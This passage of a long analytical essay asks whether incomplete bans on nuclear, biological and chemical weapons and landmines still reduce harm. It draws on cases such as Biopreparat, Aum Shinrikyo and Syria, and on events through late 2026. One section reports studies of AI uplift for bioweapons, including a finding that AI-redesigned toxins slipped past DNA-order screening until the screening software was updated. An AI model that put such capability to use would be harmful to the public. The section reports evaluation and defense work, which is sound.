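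American pressure helps explain why some allies that were tempted to build nuclear weapons did not. In the mid-1970s, South Korea tried to buy a plutonium plant from France, but dropped the plan after the United States threatened to reconsider their whole security relationship. Taiwan gave up a secret program in 1988, after one of its senior nuclear scientists, who had been spying for the CIA, escaped to the United States. Nicholas Miller argued in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) that the mere threat of American sanctions deters countries that depend on the United States. By this account, imposed sanctions tend to fail because they fall on countries that the threat did not deter.

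Coe and Vaynman proposed in 2015 that the two superpowers had colluded on non-proliferation, each making its own allies comply. CSIS finds this convincing for the Cold War but points out that it can't explain why France, China, Argentina and Brazil joined the treaty afterwards, or why the members extended it indefinitely in 1995.

Many countries never wanted the bomb or decided it was not worth having. Sweden studied nuclear weapons seriously in the 1950s, then decided it would be safer spending the money on conventional forces. Argentina and Brazil ended their rivalry and began inspecting each other's nuclear sites before either joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

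These explanations are hard to separate from the treaty because they often work through it. The treaty gave the United States something specific to press South Korea to ratify in 1975, and inspectors could then check that South Korea was complying. An alliance may remove a country's motive for building a bomb without convincing its neighbors that the motive is gone. The most likely explanation is that lack of interest accounts for most of the world's restraint, while the treaty and American pressure together stopped or slowed a much smaller number of countries that were tempted. Those countries matter most because they include nearly all of the ones that might have built a bomb.

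### Iran and the treaty in late 2026

Iran has been a member since 1970. It bought its first centrifuge designs from Khan's network and kept its enrichment work secret until an exile group exposed it in 2002. Iran says its program is peaceful, while the IAEA and Western governments say it had an organized weapons program until 2003. A 2015 agreement limited its enrichment in return for sanctions relief. The United States left it in 2018, and Iran later began enriching uranium to 60 percent, close to the 90 percent that weapons designers prefer.

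On June 12, 2025, the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its inspection agreement, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined in. Iran has kept inspectors out of the bombed sites since. The IAEA says Iran has 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 percent, enough for as many as ten bombs if enriched further, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). Inspectors should check such material every month, but by November 2026 they had not verified it for 17 months. They had been due to make their first visit to an enrichment plant at Isfahan on the day the bombing started, and they don't know its exact location.

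The United States and Israel attacked again on February 28, 2026, killing Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. A ceasefire followed on April 8. In June, Iran and the United States signed a memorandum that gave them until August 17 to agree on Iran's nuclear program and sanctions, but they missed the deadline. According to Xinhua's *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness* (2026), Iran's foreign minister said on December 5 that talks could resume if the United States was serious. Iran still had the Strait of Hormuz closed, and the United States was still blockading Iran by sea. RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* suggests that the two sides remain far apart on Iran's uranium stockpile.

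Formal enforcement procedures have done little to help. On September 9 the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council, but the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) judged that the council was unlikely to act, because Russia and China opposed the move and can veto any response. Everybody knew about the violation but could not agree on what to do next, a problem Iklé would have recognized.

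Iran has still not left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In September a member of its parliament proposed an urgent bill to withdraw. A colleague on the national security committee replied that Iran would not leave, citing instructions from higher officials. He thought Iran should withdraw only once it had a nuclear weapon, because even debating withdrawal could do the country further harm, according to Vetogate's *مقترح برلماني إيراني للانسحاب من معاهدة عدم انتشار الأسلحة النووية* (2026). By late November the committee's chairman said that withdrawal bills were ready and that parliament would pass one quickly if the leadership decided to leave, according to Haqqin.az's *Иран готов экстренно выйти из ДНЯО* (2026).

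The colleague's remark is revealing. If the treaty were only a scrap of paper, leaving it would cost nothing. But he also described the strategy that worked for North Korea, with the order changed so that the bomb comes first. The attacks have made that strategy look more attractive. Israel and the United States bombed a treaty member that had no nuclear weapon, and nobody has bombed North Korea. (North Korea also has China next door and a great deal of artillery within range of Seoul, so the bomb may not be the only reason.)

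The 2026 conference, part of the members' five-yearly review of the treaty, ended on May 22 without an agreed document, the third in a row to do so. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Arms Control Association, 2026) reports that the United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on its nuclear sites. In *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026), Mark Goodman notes that the 2015 and 2022 conferences also deadlocked over a single regional issue, which he takes as a reason to keep such issues from dominating the meetings.

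Besides Iran, Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) blames the five recognized nuclear powers, which resisted serious discussion of disarmament. Disarmament was their side of the 1968 bargain, and the other members have waited more than half a century for it. A failed conference doesn't change anyone's legal obligations, though, and no member has followed North Korea out of the treaty.

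### How much of this supports Merkle?

Several governments have refused or cheated, as Merkle predicted, but the nuclear record does not support his inference that the ban therefore achieved nothing. CSIS names Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea and Syria as treaty members that tried to cheat. Only North Korea is known to have built a bomb, and it took about twenty years from starting its reactor to its first test. A bomb needs many kilograms of material that is very hard to make, so a determined government can fail for decades, and most individuals have no chance.

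The harm also grows with the number of nuclear powers. Nine countries form 36 pairs that could fight a nuclear war, while the 25 in Kennedy's forecast would form 300. Most of these pairs have no quarrel, so the danger wouldn't rise in proportion, but it would still rise. Preventing a tenth nuclear power is therefore worthwhile even though nobody prevented the ninth, which would not be true of gray goo.

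Merkle's claim that a ban disarms the responsible is stronger. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons: More May Be Better* (1981) that nuclear weapons make their owners cautious and so help keep the peace. If he was right, a country that gives them up loses a real defense, as many Ukrainians now believe theirs did. Scott Sagan replied that military organizations have accidents and make mistakes, and that every new arsenal adds chances for both. The absence of nuclear war since 1945 is some evidence for Waltz, but several close calls during the Cold War support Sagan.

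The NPT avoided the worst of this problem by being unfair, since it let the United States keep its weapons. The United States has promised to defend South Korea, so North Korea's bomb did not give it a nuclear monopoly over the South. If North Korea alone had broken a complete nuclear ban, the result would have been far closer to what Merkle feared. But the arrangement works only while South Koreans believe the American promise. The European Leadership Network's *How opposing views on nuclear deterrence fracture the non-proliferation regime* finds that doubts about the promise are feeding debates over nuclear weapons in both South Korea and Japan. Either country could probably build a bomb much faster than North Korea did.

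## What did cheats gain from breaking the ban on biological weapons?

A nuclear bomb takes kilograms of material that only large and unusual plants can make, but germs multiply by themselves, and a factory that grows them for weapons can look much like one that grows them for vaccines. The treaty against biological weapons has no inspectors to tell the two apart. The Soviet Union's cheating comes closer than any other case to what Merkle feared. The United States gave up its germ weapons in the 1970s, while the Soviet Union signed the treaty and secretly built by far the largest biological weapons program ever, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*.

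### A treaty without inspectors

On November 25, 1969, President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons. According to a case study from the Center for the Study of Weapons of Mass Destruction, he decided to destroy the entire stockpile and confine research to defensive measures, such as vaccines and field detectors. His order, in the State Department's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35*, kept chemical weapons, however, so that the United States could deter or answer a gas attack.

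*Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol* recounts that Nixon was under pressure at the time over the use of tear gas and defoliants in Vietnam. But he also had military reasons to give up biological weapons. The United States hardly expected to need them, because germs act slowly and drift with the wind, and it already had nuclear weapons to deter a biological attack. His advisers also worried that American research would show poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction, a danger Joy later stressed when he cited Nixon's decision as a precedent.

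Britain proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons that would have banned research and allowed on-site inspections. The text negotiated by the Americans and Soviets dropped both provisions (Leitenberg, 2014, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*). The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature on April 10, 1972, and took effect in March 1975. Its members may not develop, make, stockpile, acquire, keep or transfer biological weapons, but they may still work with dangerous germs for protective and other peaceful purposes.

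A treaty member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Only Russia has ever used this procedure. In 2022 it accused the United States and Ukraine of running weapons laboratories, and the council voted down its request for an investigation.

Trager (2022) argues in *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies* that monitoring seemed less essential because some powerful countries thought biological weapons were less effective than others they had. A weapon's perceived effectiveness is a reasonable basis for deciding how much inspection to pay for, but this approach goes wrong if one party rates the weapon more highly than the others do.

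### Biopreparat

The Soviet Union had been working on biological weapons since 1928. At the end of 1971, a few months before the ban was signed, the Communist Party's Central Committee approved a massive expansion of this work, so the Soviet Union was already planning to cheat when it signed. Very few people took part in the decision. According to a National Defense University paper, even managers inside the program lacked the security clearance to learn about choices made at the top.

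Much of the new work went to Biopreparat, which the government set up in 1973 and presented as a civilian maker of medicines and vaccines. The Federation of American Scientists' *Biopreparat* lists about forty research and production sites, where about half the staff worked on new weapons and half on cures. The ministries of Defense, Health and Agriculture ran other sites. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy director, later wrote that the whole program employed more than 60,000 people at its height, about half of them at Biopreparat.

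Leitenberg reports that by 1990 the Soviet Union had tested 13 agents along with the means to deliver them. At least seven or eight plants stood ready for a major war with the United States and could have begun producing thousands of tons within a year of an order. The main scientific aim after 1972 was to use genetic engineering to get past an enemy's vaccines, antibiotics and detectors. Despite nearly two decades of this work, the stockpiles of 1990 still held only conventional strains with no genetic modification.

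### The leak at Sverdlovsk

In April 1979, people in the city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, began to die of anthrax. According to the usual account, given in *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, workers at a military plant removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent and did not replace it, and the machines then ran for several hours. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat while American agencies blamed the plant, and the two governments argued about it through the 1980s.

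Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994) settled the question in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*. They went to the city after the Soviet Union had collapsed, interviewed the victims' families, and worked out where each victim had been. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip running from the army laboratory to the southern edge of the city. Livestock had died farther south along the same line, which matched the wind direction shortly before the outbreak. Bad meat would not explain why the victims were concentrated downwind of the laboratory.

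Nobody knows exactly how many people died. Soviet reports gave 96 cases and 66 deaths, the National Security Archive says at least 68 died, and witnesses put the number at about 105. The KGB reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records.

The toll stayed in this range because anthrax hardly ever spreads from person to person. Each release infects only the people it reaches, so the harm is mostly cumulative. Smallpox is much closer to a weakest-link harm, and Alibek said the Soviet Union had made it in quantity too. In 1971 ten people caught smallpox in Aralsk, a port on the Aral Sea, and three of them died. A former Soviet general later blamed a weapons test on a nearby island, though other experts dispute this. The authorities quarantined the town and vaccinated almost everyone in it. The damage was limited, even though smallpox is contagious, because a vaccine existed and had been stockpiled.

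### How the secret came out

The Sverdlovsk outbreak gave Western governments a strong hint of the program, but they had no right to inspect. They learned its scale from people who left it. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's four main research institutes, defected to Britain in October 1989. Alibek defected in the autumn of 1992, and a University of Maryland (2013) presentation on the program calls him the second major defector.

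Getting the Soviet Union to end its biological weapons program was harder than discovering it. Leitenberg counts as many as fifteen occasions between May 1990 and July 1991 when American and British leaders or their officials pressed Mikhail Gorbachev and his foreign minister to close the program. Soviet documents show that Gorbachev knew about it, yet he repeatedly denied that it existed. This was Iklé's problem of what to do after detection, and it arose while the two governments wanted Gorbachev's help with German reunification and nuclear cuts.

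Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the program had existed and promised to end it, but he left the officials who had run it in their jobs. That September, Russia agreed to open its military laboratories to foreign visitors, then let the talks on arranging the visits drag on until they collapsed in 1996. Three of the laboratories were still closed to outsiders when Leitenberg wrote in 2014. Since 2021 the US State Department has said outright that Russia has an offensive program, which Russia denies.

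### What did the Soviet Union gain?

As far as anyone has shown, the Soviet Union never used biological weapons in the two decades of the expanded program. It could have sprayed germs from medium bombers or dropped them in clusters of small bombs, but neither method could reach any part of the United States except Alaska. (Leitenberg found no evidence for the common claim that the Soviet Union put germs on intercontinental missiles.) The targets would have been in Europe and China, and Soviet nuclear weapons could already destroy those.

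The program could not deter anyone either, because a government can't threaten its enemies with a weapon it says it does not have. It gave the Soviet Union an extra option in a world war that never happened. In that war, germs that resisted antibiotics might have killed enormous numbers of people, so a defender of Merkle's argument can fairly say the world was lucky. But NATO had nuclear weapons throughout, and a Soviet leader who ordered a germ attack would have had to expect a nuclear reply.

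The ban helped the Soviet program by removing its only rival of comparable size. It may also have made Western governments less watchful, the danger Helms later saw in the chemical treaty. But the Soviet Union had started its program 41 years before Nixon's announcement, when no other country had one, and it is hard to believe that it would have stopped if the Americans had continued theirs.

American work had helped the Soviet program. Leitenberg found that almost every line of Soviet research after 1972 followed something already visible in the American program before 1969. Soviet scientists learned about spreading germs through the air from two books by Theodor Rosebury, who had worked on the wartime American program, and the Pentagon carelessly published details of its germ bombs. The Soviet Union had its own laboratories, yet it copied far more than Merkle's argument would suggest. If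 the United States had continued its program, it would probably have given the Soviets more to copy.

American intelligence may also have given Moscow a reason to cheat. After November 1969 the FBI and the US Army used a double agent to tell the Soviets, falsely, that the United States was secretly continuing its offensive program. Officials in Washington found out and stopped the deception in 1971. Leitenberg interviewed former Soviet officials and concluded the deception had not affected the Soviet decision to cheat, though the Central Committee papers he obtained cover only 1986 to 1992 and don't mention it. Alibek later said he had believed the Americans were cheating too, until he toured their old facilities in December 1991 and found nothing. Inspections might have caught cheats and also reassured honest people on both sides.

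The ban also made the Soviet work less efficient. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a political scientist who interviewed many former weapons scientists, argues in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) that secrecy kept teams from learning from each other. Her best example is the plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, which took years to reproduce an anthrax weapon developed at Sverdlovsk, even though it had the written instructions and experienced people from other sites. An open program would have had some of the same trouble, but would not have had to hide its purpose from most of its staff.

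### Did the ban hold back defense?

Merkle's stronger claim was that a ban stops responsible people from building defenses. Hughes (2007), in *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats*, applies this to germs, arguing that a complete ban on work with smallpox, anthrax and Ebola would hinder the development of vaccines, antibiotics and detectors. That is true, but the convention never forbade work on these defenses, and Nixon's order told American scientists to continue it.

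The United States chose to neglect biological defense for much of the 1970s, partly because officials did not know what the Soviet Union was doing. After the anthrax letters of 2001, it strengthened its defenses without having to change the treaty, and in 2004 Congress set aside $5.6 billion over ten years to buy vaccines and drugs.

Some defensive work came very close to what the treaty bans. In September 2001 the New York Times reported that the Pentagon planned to recreate a modified anthrax strain that Russian scientists had described, to find out whether the American vaccine worked against it. The treaty's wording probably permits that, but a foreign government that discovered such a project would have had trouble telling it from an offensive one. Allowing defensive research lets countries maintain their defenses, but it also gives cheats an excuse for offensive work.

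The permitted work has also been dangerous. The 2001 anthrax letters killed five people and made 17 others ill. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's biological defense institute, who killed himself before he could stand trial. A National Academy of Sciences panel later found that the laboratory evidence alone did not prove the case. If the FBI was right, the attacker got his anthrax and his skill from permitted defense work, which is part of the responsible 99.99 percent.

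### Who else got the weapons?

Other members cheated too. South Africa had a small program in the 1980s that looked mainly for ways to poison individual opponents of the government. Iraq, which signed in 1972 but did not ratify until 1991, had filled bombs and missile warheads with germs and toxins by the start of the Gulf War. It never used them, probably because it feared retaliation by the United States and Israel.

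Still, few biological weapons programs are known, even though the technology needs no uranium or enrichment plants. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) credits the convention with a major part in keeping biological weapons from spreading as many people had feared. Trager adds that governments can now hardly boast about such weapons and scientists can't admit to working on them, which makes it harder to threaten anyone or recruit people. He concedes that nobody can be sure what would have happened without the treaty. The usual objection is that armies never much wanted biological weapons. That probably explains most of the restraint, as lack of interest does for nuclear weapons, but it doesn't explain why the Soviet Union and Iraq went to such trouble to hide their programs.

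Leitenberg concluded that virtually no proliferation from the Soviet program had taken place, though many people had expected it after 1991, when thousands of the program's scientists were suddenly poor. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in *Issues in Science and Technology*, called the program's legacy a serious proliferation threat. The United States and the European Union paid to convert its civilian sites to ordinary research.

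### Aum Shinrikyo

Merkle was thinking of much smaller groups than the Soviet army. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo had about 10,000 followers in Japan in 1995, or roughly 0.008 percent of the population, which is close to the share he named. It had more members in Russia, and property and businesses worth hundreds of millions of dollars by some estimates.

Its leader, a yoga teacher named Shoko Asahara, preached that a war would soon end the world and that his followers would survive it. He recruited science graduates from good universities. Seiichi Endo, who had studied virology at Kyoto, led the work on germs, and Masami Tsuchiya, an organic chemist, led the work on gas. In 1990 Asahara and 24 followers ran for parliament and lost badly, and the sect then turned to mass murder.

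Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, and several colleagues interviewed imprisoned members of the sect for *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), the most detailed history of its weapons work. From 1990 the sect tried several times to spread botulinum toxin, the poison that causes botulism, around Tokyo. Nobody is known to have fallen ill. In the summer of 1993 it released anthrax from the roof of a building it owned in the city. Neighbors complained about the smell, but none caught the disease, and scientists later found that the sect had used a harmless strain meant for animal vaccines.

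The sect's chemists had more success than its biologists. In June 1994 the sect released the nerve gas sarin at night in the city of Matsumoto, to attack judges who were hearing a case against it, and killed eight people. On March 20, 1995, with a police raid expected within days, five members punctured bags of sarin on Tokyo subway trains at rush hour. They killed 13 people, and more than 5,000 went to hospitals. The sect had built a plant to make sarin by the ton, but it never worked properly. The chemists had made the subway sarin hurriedly in a small laboratory, and it was impure. Japan hanged Asahara and 12 of his followers in 2018.

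Aum is good evidence that Merkle's remainder exists. A rich, educated group wanted to kill as many people as it could, and neither a treaty nor Japan's 1982 law against biological weapons deterred it. For years the police barely investigated the sect, in part because they were wary of interfering with a registered religion. Yet despite having money and five years of freedom, it gained nothing from biological weapons and switched to a chemical that harms only the people exposed to it.

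We can't infer much about the next sect's chances from one sect's failure. Danzig and his colleagues compared the risk to Russian roulette, because many groups may try and fail before one succeeds.

### Knowledge that is hard to write down

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley makes the most developed case that any one group is unlikely to succeed. She stresses *tacit knowledge*, meaning skill that people learn through practice, often alongside someone who already has it, and struggle to put into words. A beginner can't learn from a recipe what a healthy culture looks like or which small mistake has ruined it. She also found that good teams needed stable staff, time, and managers who let them admit failure. Aum had none of these. Endo knew viruses but worked with bacteria, and the sect's leaders set deadlines for results that were unrealistic.

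On this account, a ban does more good than you would expect from the number of countries that signed it, because it breaks up teams, stops experts from training successors, and keeps the remaining programs small and secretive. The skills then fade even if the papers are still available.

The argument has two weaknesses. Most of the programs Ben Ouagrham-Gormley studied predate cheap gene sequencing and commercial DNA synthesis, and companies now sell kits or services for many steps that once required hands-on skill. The need for tacit knowledge also doesn't stop someone who already has it, as the Ivins case suggests.

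### Does AI lower the barrier?

On December 7, 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told diplomats in Geneva that new tools were making biology's destructive power more accessible, according to *AI boosting biological weapons threat* in Hürriyet Daily News. If people trying to make biological weapons lack information, a chatbot trained on the scientific literature could supply much of it. But if they lack practice, the chatbot would have to guide them through the work as a patient supervisor would, and experiments are needed to find out whether it can.

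By 2025, AI models had outscored experts on a written test of virology. That April, the nonprofit SecureBio and its partners published the *Virology Capabilities Test*, a set of questions about practical laboratory problems whose answers are hard to look up. Expert virologists averaged 22 percent on questions in their own specialties, and OpenAI's model o3 got 44 percent. The next month, Anthropic reported a small trial in which people wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who had its model Claude Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high as those who had only the internet. Anthropic released the model with stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that such help was dangerous.

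The laboratory results are less alarming. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a trial in the summer of 2025 in which the research group Active Site gave 153 people with little laboratory experience a series of tasks modeled on work with viruses. Half could use AI models and half only the internet. About 5 percent of the AI group and 7 percent of the internet group finished the core tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks. Pooling the results, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.6.

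This is what Ben Ouagrham-Gormley would have predicted, and it is the best evidence on her side. But it doesn't rule out a large effect, and the models tested are more than a year old. The participants were also not much like Endo, who had a graduate education and years to practice. AI may help a half-trained person more than a novice, because someone with some training can carry out good advice. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that changes suggested by its model GPT-5 had made a standard laboratory procedure 79 times as efficient. Trained scientists at the company Red Queen Bio did the physical work.

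AI can also help with design. In September 2025 researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported the first complete virus genomes written by AI. They tested about 300 designs, and 16 worked. These viruses infect only bacteria, and the researchers had kept viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of the training data. The following month a team led by Microsoft scientists reported in *Science* that AI could redesign known toxins so that the software DNA companies use to check orders missed many of the new versions. The companies updated the software before the paper came out, and it then caught nearly all the designs most likely to work.

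The companies' screening can work because even small groups have to buy supplies. If a few dozen suppliers obey a ban, it can still stop most of the few thousand malicious people who would ignore it. But if AI makes each attempt twice as likely to succeed, the expected number of successes doubles, just as it would if twice as many people tried. A ban that was tolerable when nearly every attempt failed may then no longer be tolerable, even if no one new defies it.

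### Talks on verification

The convention had 189 member states in September 2025, according to The Washington Times (2025), and it still has no inspectors. Its members spent years in the 1990s negotiating a legally binding agreement that would have added inspections, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. Hughes wrongly writes that the United States left the convention, but he is right that the Bush administration acted to protect the secrets of drug companies and of American biological defense. This is the same trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe, with defensive laboratories as what the state needs to hide from inspectors.

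Some specialists now doubt that inspections could ever work. Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, explains that the same equipment and processes can make a medicine or a weapon, so an observer can't immediately tell which one is being made. The Soviet case suggests that inspections could still detect large programs. In January 1991 American and British experts visited four Biopreparat sites and left convinced that the work was offensive, although their hosts denied it. To meet the standard of effective verification, inspectors would need to find plants that could make tons of germs for a war. They would have little chance of finding another Endo, whom police and suppliers are better placed to find.

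President Trump unexpectedly reopened the subject in September 2025, when he told the UN General Assembly that his administration would pioneer "an AI verification system that everyone can trust." Russia called the idea brilliant. Fluegel noted in December that nothing had followed, and that no expert he knew of expected AI to solve the problem by itself.

The formal talks take place in a working group members set up in 2022. It decides by consensus, so any government can block a result. Iran and Russia had objected in the sessions before August 2026, according to CBW Events. At the August session, the United States also objected several times and questioned the words "legally-binding" in the passage on verification. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports that controls on exports of materials and know-how also remained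 deeply contested.

On the last day, the delegates reached a compromise on verification, drafted by a Dutch diplomat. It covered only the topics that a future working group would discuss. By then the delegates had agreed, at least informally, on about 93 percent of their report, but an Italian ambassador warned that the process could implode if they failed to finish it.

The final session opened on December 7, with five days to settle the rest. Guterres reminded the delegates that the convention gives them no way to verify compliance (The Brussels Times, *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*, 2026). If the delegates agree, their recommendations will go to a 2027 conference of all members, which could then set up the group to discuss verification.

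## Do bans on chemical weapons and landmines help when some states keep using them?

The Chemical Weapons Convention has inspectors, unlike the biological weapons treaty. The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 has none, and several of the biggest military powers never joined it. Governments have broken or ignored both. But the harm from gas and mines grows with the number used, so a country that destroys its own stock prevents some injuries whatever other countries do. Merkle's claim that an incomplete ban has no effect should therefore be weakest for these weapons. His other claim, that a ban weakens those who obey it, is harder to dismiss, and five European governments acted on it in 2025 when they moved to leave the Mine Ban Treaty.

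### How the chemical weapons ban works

A country that joins the Chemical Weapons Convention must declare all its chemical weapons and the factories that made them. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) then sends inspectors to check and seal the inventory. They watch while the country burns the agents or breaks them down chemically. Inspectors also visit ordinary chemical plants and look most closely at those that handle substances with few uses besides weapons. The convention forbids using any toxic chemical as a weapon, including chlorine, but it can't make countries give up chlorine, because waterworks need it.

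Eight countries declared stockpiles: Albania, India, Iraq, Libya, Russia, Syria, the United States and one that asked not to be named, which almost everyone takes to be South Korea. Together they declared 72,304 metric tons of chemical agents, about 94 percent of it Russian or American. Russia and the United States both missed the final 2012 deadline for destroying their stockpiles. Russia announced in 2017 that it had finished. The United States destroyed its last weapons in July 2023, which completed the destruction of all the stockpiles that members had declared.

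The Chemical Weapons Convention has 193 members. Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have not signed it, and Israel has signed but not ratified it. South Korea's defense ministry has estimated that North Korea holds 2,500 to 5,000 tons of chemical weapons. Even if the higher figure is right, members have destroyed more than nine-tenths of the combined total of declared and North Korean stocks under the convention.

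That calculation leaves out whatever members have hidden. To find it, the convention lets any member demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory at short notice, but no member has ever done so. A government that asks for an inspection risks finding nothing and looking foolish, and it may have to admit inspectors in return.

### Syria before and after joining

On August 21, 2013, rockets filled with the nerve gas sarin hit Ghouta, a group of rebel-held suburbs of Damascus. Estimates of the dead run from a few hundred to the American government's figure of 1,429. Syria had not joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. It joined within weeks, under a deal between the United States and Russia, after President Obama threatened air strikes. It declared about 1,300 tons of chemicals, and ships had taken all of it out of the country by June 2014.

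Syria had not declared its entire chemical weapons program, and it continued to carry out chemical attacks. Its helicopters began dropping barrels of chlorine in spring 2014. In April 2017, sarin killed more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun. UN and OPCW investigators blamed the Syrian air force, partly because impurities in the sarin matched the chemicals Syria had handed over. Russia then used its veto to end that investigation. The OPCW's members voted in 2018 to let the organization name culprits itself, and its investigators found Syria responsible for several more attacks, including one with chlorine that killed 43 people in Douma in April 2018.

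By early 2019, the Global Public Policy Institute, a Berlin think tank, had counted at least 336 chemical attacks in the Syrian war and attributed about 98 percent of them to the government. Roughly 90 percent came after the August 2013 Ghouta attack, which led Syria to join the Chemical Weapons Convention, so by that count joining the treaty looks worthless.

The Syrian Network for Human Rights has recorded about 1,500 deaths from chemical attacks in the whole war, including 1,144 at Ghouta. The other 300 or more attacks together killed fewer than 400 people. Most attacks after Ghouta used chlorine, which is far less deadly than sarin and which people can often smell in time to run. The government still had some sarin but no longer had hundreds of tons of the ingredients. Throughout the war it killed far more people with ordinary bombs, so civilians who escaped the gas were still in danger.

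It is debatable how much of this credit the convention deserves. Syria joined because it feared American missiles. But someone still had to find out what Syria had and how to get rid of it, and the OPCW already had inspectors and procedures for both. The destruction also mattered later, when rebels overthrew President Assad in December 2024 and took over his bases. The amount of chemicals they inherited is unknown, but it was surely much less than the 1,300 tons they could have inherited otherwise.

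Ghouta also shows how small a remainder can kill many people. The larger rockets that UN investigators examined there could each hold about 56 liters of sarin. If a dozen landed, the attack used roughly 730 kilograms, or 0.001 percent of the weight of all the agents that the convention's members have declared. A ban that missed only that much would have passed Reynolds's test of 99.999 percent and still allowed the worst chemical attack in 25 years. The comparison with gray goo fails because such a ban would also have prevented many other attacks.

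### Novichok and Ukraine

Five months after Russia announced that it had destroyed its chemical weapons, someone put a nerve agent on the front-door handle of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian double agent living in Salisbury, England. Skripal, his daughter and a police officer survived. Dawn Sturgess, who had no connection to them, died that July after her partner found a discarded perfume bottle containing the poison. The poison was a novichok, one of a family of nerve agents that Soviet chemists had developed in secret and Russia had never declared. A British public inquiry concluded in December 2025 that President Putin must have authorized the attack. Russia denies involvement.

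In 2019 the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention, including Russia, added novichoks to the list of most tightly controlled chemicals. The following August, a poison from the same family nearly killed the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. Inspectors who measure stockpiles in tons will not find a weapon small enough to fit in a perfume bottle. A country could destroy 99.99 percent of its stock and still have enough to assassinate individuals, though not enough to gas an army or a city.

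In May 2024, the United States accused Russia of using chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War, on the battlefield in Ukraine. Dutch and German intelligence agencies said in July 2025 that the practice had become widespread. By then Ukraine had counted about 9,000 chemical attacks, most of them with tear gas. The convention allows police to use tear gas but forbids it in war, because it drives soldiers out of their trenches into gunfire. The OPCW has confirmed tear gas in samples that Ukraine collected at the front, without saying who used it. Russia denies the charge and accuses Ukraine of the same.

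The Dutch defense minister linked three Ukrainian deaths directly to Russian gas, though nobody can count the soldiers who were killed because the gas forced them into the open. Russia has used chemicals to make its artillery and drones more effective, but it has not used nerve agents to wipe out Ukrainian units. Its treaty obligations may have had little to do with that restraint, since it also had reason to fear how NATO would respond.

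Most governments accused of using chemical weapons since 2014 belong to the convention. The main exception is North Korea, whose agents had the leader's half-brother killed with the nerve agent VX at a Malaysian airport in 2017. The remainder has therefore consisted less of countries that refused to join the convention than of members that violated it and faced little punishment. The OPCW took away Syria's vote in 2021, eight years after the Ghouta attack, and Russia merely failed to win reelection to the executive council.

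### Were the countries that gave up gas left defenseless?

Some historical evidence supports the view that fear of retaliation restrains states more than bans do. In the Second World War, Germany, Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States all had gas, but none of them used it on the others' armies. Italy gassed Ethiopians in the 1930s, Japan gassed Chinese troops, and Iraq gassed Iranians and Kurds in the 1980s, and none of these victims could retaliate with gas.

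South Korea is the best test since then. It finished destroying its chemical weapons in 2008 while North Korea kept thousands of tons just across the border, and the North has not used gas against it. South Korea has masks, a much stronger air force and an American ally with nuclear weapons, and any of these is likely to worry North Korea's leaders more than the South's old shells did. The United States can also deter a gas attack with other weapons, as its senators knew when they approved the treaty in 1997.

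A poorer country without allies has fewer alternatives if it gives up chemical weapons. But gas would help it less than it might expect, because trained enemy troops with masks can keep fighting, and its own soldiers would have to wear masks too. Ukrainian soldiers who face tear gas and chloropicrin need working filters, and the convention doesn't limit how many they can have. The Syrians killed at Ghouta had no means of retaliating, but this wasn't the result of a treaty.

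### A landmine treaty without the great powers

Antipersonnel mines explode when a person steps on them or comes near. Members of the Mine Ban Treaty promise never to use, make, acquire, keep or transfer them. They have four years to destroy their stocks, apart from some mines they may keep to train deminers, and ten years to clear their minefields, unless they get an extension. The treaty still allows mines designed to stop vehicles and directional charges that a soldier sets off by hand.

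Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, got the landmine treaty by going around the UN's disarmament talks, where any government could block agreement. According to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), he closed a conference in Ottawa in October 1996 by inviting governments to return fourteen months later to sign a complete ban. In December 1997, 122 countries did. The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan did not sign and still haven't joined.

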